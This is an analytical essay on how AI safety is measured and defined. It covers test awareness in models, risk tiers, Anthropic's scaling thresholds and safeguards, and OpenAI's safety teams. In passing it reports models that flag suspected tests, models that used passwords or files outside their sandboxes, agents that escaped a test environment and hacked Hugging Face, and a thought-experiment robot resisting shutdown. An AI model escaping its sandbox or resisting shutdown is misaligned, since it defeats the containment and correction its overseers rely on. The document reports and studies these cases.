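Models seem less likely to suspect a test in ordinary use. Exame reports on a study in which six OpenAI models wrote that they might be in a test in 57 to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6 to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of Codex. Those figures leave out any suspicions the models didn't write down, and newer models can reason more without writing. Records of real use are still a useful check on test results, although serious failures may be too rare to show up in them before they do harm.

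In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 took unsafe actions at about one thirteenth the rate of Mythos 5. Even if it behaves the same way in real use, the total number of unsafe actions could rise because people may trust it with more tasks. If they gave it 20 times as many similar tasks, it would take about 60% more unsafe actions than Mythos 5.

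## Where does an AI system sit on a scale from unsafe to safe?

A hospital choosing between two AI systems, or a regulator deciding whether to allow one, has to judge a whole system from test results like these. The kind of scale they can use depends on how far safety and capability can be separated.

If safety is independent of capability, every AI system has a place on a safety scale that is separate from the scale of capability. Armstrong and colleagues assumed this in their race model.

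If capability is part of risk, the same safeguards can leave a stronger system in a different place. Suppose *n* people try to misuse a system, its safeguards stop a share *g* of the attempts, and each successful attempt does *h* units of harm. The expected harm is

$$n(1-g)h$$

If safeguards stop 99% of 100 attempts at misuse, a weak system that does 1 unit of harm per success causes 1 unit, and a strong system that does 50 units per success causes 50. The strong system's safeguards would have to stop 99.98% of attempts to reduce its harm to the weak system's level. Greater capability can also reduce harm from accidents, as with the medical chatbot that stops inventing doses.

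If several factors matter, putting systems on a single scale requires choosing how much weight each factor gets. The table compares three invented systems. The first designs enzymes better than any chemist and does nothing else. The second is a cheap phone chatbot that answers any question, often badly and differently each time. The third is an office assistant that does most desk jobs at an expert's level. Each has a score from 0 to 10 for strength, breadth and unsteadiness, with higher scores meaning more risk. Breadth is the range of tasks, not the evenness that Burden and Hernández-Orallo call generality. Unsteadiness is roughly a lack of what they call agent control. The last three columns give weighted averages. In each column, a different factor counts for 60% and the other two count for 20% each.

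| System | Strength | Breadth | Unsteadiness | Risk, mostly strength | Risk, mostly breadth | Risk, mostly unsteadiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme designer | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Phone chatbot | 2 | 8 | 9 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Office assistant | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The chatbot is the safest of the three systems if strength counts most, and the most dangerous if unsteadiness counts most. Someone worried about poisons would probably emphasise strength, while a consumer agency that receives complaints about bad advice would emphasise unsteadiness. They could agree on every score in the table and still rank the systems differently.

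Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. The office assistant scores at least as high as the enzyme designer on each factor, so it can't come out safer as long as all three factors count as risks. An average also assumes that each factor adds to the risk independently of the others. If strength is mainly dangerous in combination with breadth, it makes more sense to multiply them. Adding strength and breadth gives the assistant 18 and the chatbot 10, while multiplying them gives 81 and 16.

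Real test results conflict in the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, its broadest test of alignment. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Whether Opus 5.5 is the company's safest model depends on which result matters more to the person asking.

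### Counting dangerous traits

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes risk tiers that need no explicit weights. The institute, a non-profit that wants binding safety standards for AI, counts how many of three traits a system has to a high degree. They are the same three that the Singapore Consensus uses:

- *Autonomy* is strong if the system can carry out tasks of many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight.
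- *Generality*, here in the sense of breadth, is strong if the system does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones.
- *Intelligence* is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong trait | Nothing | Nothing |
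| 1 | One strong trait | Nothing | A safety audit by national authorities |
| 2 | Two strong traits | Registration with a national authority | An approved estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets requirements such as a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ calculations to train, or more than 10²⁰ a second to run | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the limit | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the limit |

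DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, is in tier 1 because it is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 is also in tier 1, because it was general but unreliable. OpenAI's o3 is in tier 2. The requirement for tier 2 is modeled on the rules for American nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million.

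Counting the traits treats all three as equally important. The hypothetical enzyme designer and phone chatbot would both be in tier 1, whatever harm a regulator feared from them. The cut-offs also hide large differences in ability, since a system slightly worse than human experts gets the same mark for intelligence as one that can barely spell.

A developer can move a system down a tier by removing a trait, for instance by requiring a person to approve each step. Adding a filter against misuse doesn't change the tier, though it may help the system meet the tier's requirements. The tier therefore describes how dangerous a system could be, and the institute calls a system "Tool AI" if the guarantee that people can control it is good enough for its tier. This sensibly treats capability as part of risk without confusing it with safety, but today's systems may be unable to meet the standard it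 sets for tier 3. The institute describes neural networks as unverifiable, and hopes that AI systems will soon write code that people can verify instead.

### Thresholds for particular harms

AI companies have their own schemes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 2026, sets thresholds for specific dangers instead of general traits.

| Danger | What crosses the threshold | Main measures Anthropic plans |
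|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Filters against misuse, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security controls |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model that could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop such a weapon | At least the same protections for a wider set of uses, and advice to policymakers on detection and response |
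| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A system that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and deceive | Regular reports on the system's abilities and tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
| Automated research | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is probably due to AI | Logs of all critical AI development, alignment audits, ambitious security projects and outside review |

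"Doubling" means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, which the company would need to see in one year.

A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. These reduce the remaining risk, which Anthropic commits to assessing separately for each danger, but the model stays above the threshold. The threshold for misaligned AI is unusual because it also depends on how the model is used. A model could cross it without any change in its abilities if a company gave it access to important systems and came to rely on it.

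The earlier versions linked capability to safeguards more rigidly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't, because it fears that the least careful developers would then set the pace. It still makes some commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

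A model's *absolute* risk is the danger it poses after safeguards, and its *marginal* risk is what it adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If a criminal can get nine tenths of the same help from a competitor's model, the marginal risk may be only a tenth of the absolute risk. A model can therefore look safer on the marginal scale because a competitor has released a dangerous one. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small. If marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead, the company's board and a separate trust must also approve the risk report.

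### One model, two releases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Any difference in risk between the two must therefore come from the safeguards and the users.

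Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect high-risk requests. According to Help Net Security, the classifiers block tasks such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, and most biology research. When they block a request, a less capable model normally answers it instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology).

The Future of Life Institute's tiers would not distinguish between the two releases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents. The model seems to have all three traits, so both releases would belong in tier 3, or in tier 4 if the model exceeds the computing limits. Anthropic's capability thresholds for weapons would not separate the releases either, because those thresholds are based on what the model can do.

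Such ratings leave out who can use a model and what safeguards it has. To take invented numbers, suppose 10 million people use Fable and 100 of them want to do serious harm. If the safeguards stop 99% of those 100, one gets through. One also gets through if 10,000 vetted people use Mythos, one of them has fooled the vetting, and nothing else stops that person. If Anthropic gave Mythos to all 10 million people, all 100 would get through, even though the model is the same in all three cases.

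The two releases differ in safety while the model's capability stays the same. As a system, however, Fable is less capable than Mythos at cybersecurity and biology, because its users often get a weaker model's answer. In other areas the difference seems small. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* describes a similar pattern in the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which performed about equally at coding and reasoning, while Fable 5's safeguards prevented almost all successful cyberattacks. The safeguards make the system safer by removing some of its capabilities, but they leave most of the useful ones intact. The main drawback is for people who do legitimate work in the blocked fields.

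Better safeguards can block fewer harmless requests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. We can't confirm that they are from the number of blocks. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the new ones block 4,500. If the new ones still catch all 100, 5,500 more harmless requests get answered. If they miss 50, the number of blocks changes by only about 1%, which nobody would notice. To test robustness, people have to try to get past the classifiers.

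Safeguards can also change a release decision quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first considered a Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and restricted it to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released Fable 5 to the public, which was more capable than anything it had released before. If Anthropic judged both cases correctly, improved safeguards more than offset the added capability.

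### Same verdict, different safeguards

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. During 2026 it placed Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 ("with some uncertainty") and Opus 5.5 between the two. It did not place Mythos 5.2 above CB-2 either. The judgment on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

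| Model | Has it crossed CB-2? | Biology safeguards for general users |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No, but a less clear case than earlier models | Strict, in Fable 5 |
| Opus 5 | No | Looser than Fable 5's |
| Mythos 5.1 | No, with some uncertainty | The same as Fable 5's, in Fable 5.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | No | The same as Fable 5.1's |
| Mythos 5.2 | No | Strict, in Fable 5.2 |

The verdict on CB-2 was the same each time, yet Opus 5 got looser safeguards than the others. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, asks why Fable needs stricter biology classifiers if Opus 5 does not. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 had weaknesses, such as checking its work unproductively and overcomplicating tasks. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, Anthropic found that the stronger Opus 5.5 had biology and cybersecurity abilities comparable to those of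 Mythos 5.1 and applied the same protections. Varying the safeguards among models with the same verdict seems reasonable, since danger doesn't begin all at once at CB-2, but it means that an outsider can't tell from the threshold alone which safeguards a model will get.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2 shows how much judgment goes into placing a system on this scale. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on exercises in which teams worked with the model on research problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two exercises, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how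 new an idea was or cited barely relevant papers.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what result would have led to the opposite conclusion, and doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance. His complaint is fair, because outsiders can't check a threshold without a stated number, and each model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last. Anthropic's policy updates show that it also revised the wording of the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, so its verdicts before and after that date may not be comparable.

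Even a numerical threshold can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks the company should have treated the threshold as crossed. The estimate and the threshold may not measure quite the same thing, because researchers can work twice as fast without making models improve twice as fast. But even if they do, 1.9 is so close to 2 that ordinary error in the estimate could determine which side of the threshold a model falls on.

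### Is safety a property of a model?

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected rating models for safety. They argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, that the question of whether a model is safe is meaningless without a context. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

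Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from attempts to solve misuse inside the model alone, because the model usually lacks the information needed to recognise it. Suppose a bank clerk and a swindler each ask for a polite letter telling customers to confirm their account details by Friday. The two letters could be identical, and the harm depends on who sends them and where the replies go. The swindler has every reason to hide this, and better training can't supply the missing facts. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise the search for a level of training computation above which models become dangerous, because policymakers have no meaningful basis for choosing one. The Future of Life Institute's tier 4 uses such a limit.

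Safety engineers have long judged other machines by how safe they are in a particular setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream": it looks for dangers that are not specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

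*AI Safety Is a Category Error* takes the downstream view to an extreme. It describes an app whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside is, the app can only label pictures, and a wrong label injures nobody. The example works because the engineer has removed almost everything a capable model could do. But customers want a coding agent to write and run programs, which gives it many more ways to cause harm. Its safety then depends on whether its sandbox contains it, and in Anthropic's tests, some models used passwords or files from outside their sandboxes.

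Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This claim is modest, and there is a stronger case that some dangers come from the model itself. A model can keep a tendency to deceive, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, from one job to another, even if the damage depends on the job.

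Both sides can be right if they are talking about different quantities. Let *h*(*m*, *x*) be the expected harm from model *m* in context *x*. Suppose a weak and a strong model have these values:

| Context | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| App that only labels hot dogs | 0 | 0 |
| Pharmacy where staff check each dose | 5 | 2 |
| Criminal group with no safeguards in its way | 1 | 100 |

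The models are equally safe in the app, and the strong one is safer in the pharmacy and far more dangerous in the hands of criminals. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, there is no answer until someone names the context. An evaluator could average over contexts according to how likely they are, but that is another choice of weights. The worst case, on the other hand, depends only on the model once the evaluator has fixed the range of contexts:

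$$h_{\max}(m) = \max_x h(m, x)$$

The worst case here is 5 for the weak model and 100 for the strong one. It would be a poor guide to everyday use, because ordinary computers also have terrible worst cases and people rightly keep using them. It matters most when the developer can no longer choose the context because the model has been published for anyone to download or stolen. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same worst case, since a thief who copied the underlying model could run it without Fable's classifiers.

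## Who decides what counts as safety research, and what follows from the label?

The engineers who build Fable 5.2's classifiers are clearly doing safety work. Research on how the underlying model stores facts is harder to classify as safety, capabilities or neither. The label can affect who gets a grant, who joins a company's safety team and who may read the results. No authority decides what counts as safety research, so researchers, funders and companies apply their own criteria.

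### Motive, topic, effect or understanding

Some alignment researchers classify work by motive, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by a project's aim. One of them proposes that work is alignment research if it mainly aims to make AI aligned, and capabilities research if it mainly aims to make AI more capable. He argues that motives are easier to judge than effects because people usually state them. He also wants to persuade people who wonder how to build AGI to wonder instead whether it would be aligned.

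Critics of this proposal point out that it would count training a frontier model as alignment research, as long as the team mainly wanted to study the model's alignment. Readers also couldn't classify a paper without knowing its author's motives, and grants might go to applicants who had learned to say the right things. The proposal's defender conceded that funders should ask whether the research looks useful, whatever the applicant's intentions. Motive is a poor basis for judging other people's research, though it may help researchers choose their own.

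Judging research by its expected effect on risk avoids this problem, but one of the critics gives three reasons why it is difficult:

- Nobody can predict the uses of good research. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that apply to all life.
- Researchers disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard, as Yudkowsky does, may consider most existing alignment research useless or harmful.
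- Most AI research improves performance on narrow tasks and has little effect on general capabilities or on alignment. The critic calls it applications research.

He suggests classifying research by the kind of understanding that researchers seek. Typically, capabilities research improves a model's average performance by whatever method works, while alignment research looks for the worst things a model might do, however rarely, and tries to explain the thinking behind them. Most projects fall between the two.

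He compares the focus on worst cases to computer security. In principle every programmer could write secure software, but this rarely happens unless some team makes security its main job. He illustrates the focus on explanation by comparing AI research to psychology in the 1950s, when many psychologists studied behaviour and ignored what went on in the mind.

This criterion lets a reader classify a paper from its contents, but it excludes some useful safety work. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas may need no theory of how the chatbot thinks, and proving that a driverless tractor stops for children would presumably count as applications research. Deeper understanding also doesn't always favour safety. The critic himself expects most scientific work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training, to help people design better optimisers.

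One proposal on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is to judge research by its effect on each risk and benefit separately, instead of by the labels "safety" and "capabilities". Its example is *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check. These methods make misalignment less likely by giving AI systems more accurate feedback, but they also make the systems easier to sell, which could bring misuse and arms races sooner.

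Suppose one person expects a new oversight method to cut the chance of a disaster from misaligned AI from 10% to 7%, but to raise the chance of one from misuse from 4% to 6%. By these estimates, the sum of the two risks falls by one percentage point. A second person agrees about misuse but expects the method to cut the misalignment risk from 2% to 1.4%, so by their estimates the sum rises by 1.4 points. An argument over the word "safety" could easily hide the fact that these two people disagree about misalignment. Assessing each risk separately makes that clear, though it doesn't settle the disagreement.

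Interpretability research shows how much the criteria differ. For example, a researcher working mainly out of curiosity might figure out how a language model retrieves facts from earlier in a conversation.

| Criterion | Is her project safety research? |
|---|---|
| Motive | No. It is basic science, though the same project would count if she had done it to make AI safer |
| Topic | Yes, because interpretability is a standard topic in AI safety, but it is also one in AI ethics |
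| Expected effect | Unclear. Her findings might help someone detect deception, or help someone else design a faster model, as the work on induction heads did |
| Kind of understanding | Partly. She explains how the model works inside, but she isn't looking for its worst behaviour |

Her work clearly counts as safety research only if we judge it by its topic and ignore why she did it and what people will do with it.

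### Engineers, alignment researchers and ethicists

Labelling by topic also requires agreement on which topics belong to AI safety, and several research communities claim the name. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, with "AI Safety" as its short form. An engineering journal had already published an article in 1995 on whether "safe AI" was possible.

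The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes two groups that use the term "safety". Safety engineers have long experience with autonomous systems, including flight aids that don't use AI. They set requirements for a system and collect evidence that it meets them. The other group worries about AI smarter than humans and asks how to give machines the same goals as people. One of its standard examples, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off.

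Fearnley and Habli explain that safety engineers usually consider a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. Which risks are acceptable depends on the industry and the use. Engineers often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. The British nuclear industry started this practice more than 60 years ago.

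Safety engineers may find it strange to ask whether safety can be separated from capabilities. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that in systems engineering a "capability" is the ability to carry out a specified course of action under a set of requirements. An emergency brake that fails to stop a train lacks a capability in this sense and is also unsafe. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the paper rejects claims of "general" safety. It also argues that AI developers' loose use of the word "safety" has helped them promote defence systems that depart from established military standards.

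AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and transparency, usually in systems already in use. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two complaints that keep ethics and safety researchers apart. Ethicists say speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers say demands for "justice" are often too vague for an engineer to implement.

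Roytburg and Miller also measured the divide. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for keywords typical of each field, used a language model to remove irrelevant results, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They found that 83.1% of co-authorships were between researchers in the same field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

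The 83.1% probably exaggerates the divide. Each author is labeled by the keywords in their papers, and a shared paper counts toward both coauthors' labels, so coauthors tend to have the same label even if neither prefers to work with people from their own field. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* reports the suggestion that "AI safety" is a well-funded, well-connected community rather than a concept. That reading explains why two similar experiments can get different labels if only one comes from a laboratory known for safety. It is less helpful to a funder, who would have to support whatever the community was doing.

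### A map of 3,550 papers

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what the ethics and safety communities study. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier survey and added 1,397 from laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research and from individual researchers. They compared the words in the titles and abstracts. One author then read all 3,550 in random order and gave each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy, first from its own field's list and then from both fields' lists.

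Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, exclusion and toxic language, and with remedies for unfairness. Safety papers dealt most often with badly specified or badly evaluated systems, and with ways to make systems robust. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do. Only safety researchers were studying how to monitor a model's chain of thought. Even so, the two fields share several concerns, which they approach differently:

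| Shared concern | In AI ethics | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explanations that people can use, and accountability when a system fails | Understanding and monitoring a system so that it doesn't fail |
| Benchmarks | Whether they lead to fair outcomes | Whether they reveal poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Governance | Who is liable for harm | Whether systems stay reliable from design to retirement |
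| Data that changes over time | Whether a system stays fair | Whether it keeps performing well |

The safety papers have also become more like the ethics papers over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the fields may be converging, but they warn that AI writing tools may just be making all abstracts sound alike.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that did not focus on AI safety, but the papers they kept include a good deal of work that many people would call capabilities research. Some covered self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, and others covered reinforcement learning that needs fewer attempts. Both can make AI cheaper and more capable. Efficiency is one of the general goals that count against a project on Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist. A count of "safety papers" may therefore be a poor measure of how much work favours safety over capabilities.

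### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has undergone *concept creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later came to include single or unintended acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep because the harm is milder. It also came to include adults shunning a colleague, which he calls horizontal creep because the harm is of a new kind.

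Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition. They find vertical creep in work on chatbots that leave users anxious or dependent, and horizontal creep in work on systemic injustice and human extinction. They attribute this mainly to the technology, since older machines could injure people physically but couldn't hold regular conversations with lonely teenagers.

They see two benefits. People who assess risks look at more of the harm that AI can do, and anyone writing a safety case has to state which harms they mean. One drawback is conflict within the field. The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom they quote, compares the situation to asking the US workplace safety agency to handle discrimination and layoffs too. In Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint from the other side. He wants different names for stopping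 AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly.

Fearnley and Habli warn that a broader meaning of "safety" also makes safetywashing easier. A company whose new model writes clearer sentences could present this capability improvement as a safety improvement by saying that it reduces confusion, and therefore harm.

Fearnley and Habli's evidence for creep is a set of quotations from governments, institutes and researchers, not counts of how people used the word over time. The quotations are good evidence that the word now has many meanings, but weaker evidence that one meaning grew out of another. Concern about extinction doesn't seem to have spread from engineering. The Singularity Institute was worrying about superhuman AI a decade before Yampolskiy coined his phrase, so two groups may have adopted the same word independently.

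Some engineers would accept part of the expansion. *Risk of What?* (2025) supports adding non-physical harms to the engineers' definition but cautions against adding systemic ones.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

Inside a company, the label can determine who gets computing power and who has a say in a release. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than humans. Like Anthropic more recently, the team hoped to hand alignment research to an AI system, which it would run on a vast scale. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT would continue separately.

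OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

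The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year or most of it at the end. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said that many teams would contribute to solving it. It could therefore have brought the total closer to 20% by counting more of its other work as alignment, without giving the team any more computing power.

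Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn understood this as a shift from theories about future models to testing models under development.

Later teams did not last long either. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI set up the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, then disbanded it and moved its seven members elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

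In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied this, but said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI agreed that the work had been divided by subject, but disagreed about whether there was still a team.

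### A separate team or safety work everywhere?

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued for integration in a memo to staff, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is a serious argument, because a team that first sees a model two weeks before its release can recommend a filter but can't change what the model learned in training.

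Integration also makes sense if the causes of safety and capabilities are hard to separate. Deciding what a model is rewarded for affects both its skill and its honesty, so it would be odd to exclude alignment researchers from that decision.

The comparison with computer security supports having a separate team, because work that is everyone's responsibility often gets done last. Constantin adds that after OpenAI divided the work by subject, no single team had an overview of it. For example, the biology group might find that a model can plan a dangerous experiment but can't order the materials, while the cybersecurity group finds that the same model can break into suppliers' accounts. Each result might look tolerable alone, so somebody has to consider them together.

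The head of an integrated group also has to weigh a launch date against a safety concern, and may be responsible for both. But a separate team isn't necessarily independent. The Superalignment team had its own name, famous leaders and a public promise, and it still depended on executives for chips.

A company can have safety staff work with the people who train a model, and have other staff who don't answer to them check the result. Safety engineering offers a reason to do both. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes an essay by David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026. He argues that the company fixes problems only after they appear, and that AI developers should learn from nuclear power and aviation, where no single fault or mistake should be enough to cause a disaster. OpenAI's reorganisations have done more to bring safety staff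 together with the people who train models than to provide independent checks.

### Grants and secrets

Labels also affect who pays for research outside companies. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that the UK's AI Security Institute created. It said companies like itself are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that it wants to support other approaches people can pursue elsewhere. This divides the work by the resources it needs, not by whether it might advance capabilities.

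A funder who wants to avoid advancing capabilities needs a further rule. A rule about motives is easy to apply, but applicants soon learn which motives to state. The funder can get better evidence by asking applicants to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, but most of that evidence arrives after the funder has spent the money.

The label can also determine whether outsiders ever see a borderline result, because Anthropic generally keeps its capabilities research private. If it had classified its work on induction heads as capabilities research and kept it private, neither the designers of H3 nor safety researchers elsewhere could have used it. The researcher who wants to define alignment research by motive doesn't want motives to decide what gets published. He favours publication, with a few exceptions, and thinks companies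 should publish more.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to share safety findings even when everyone agrees they are about safety. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the incident from outside. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings had to do with raising safety concerns.

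Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But an investigator trying to find out why an agent escaped may need to know how the company trained it, and a competitor would like to know that too. Calling the work safety research doesn't make the information less valuable to a rival, so a company that wants outside scrutiny has to agree in advance on what its researchers may tell investigators.
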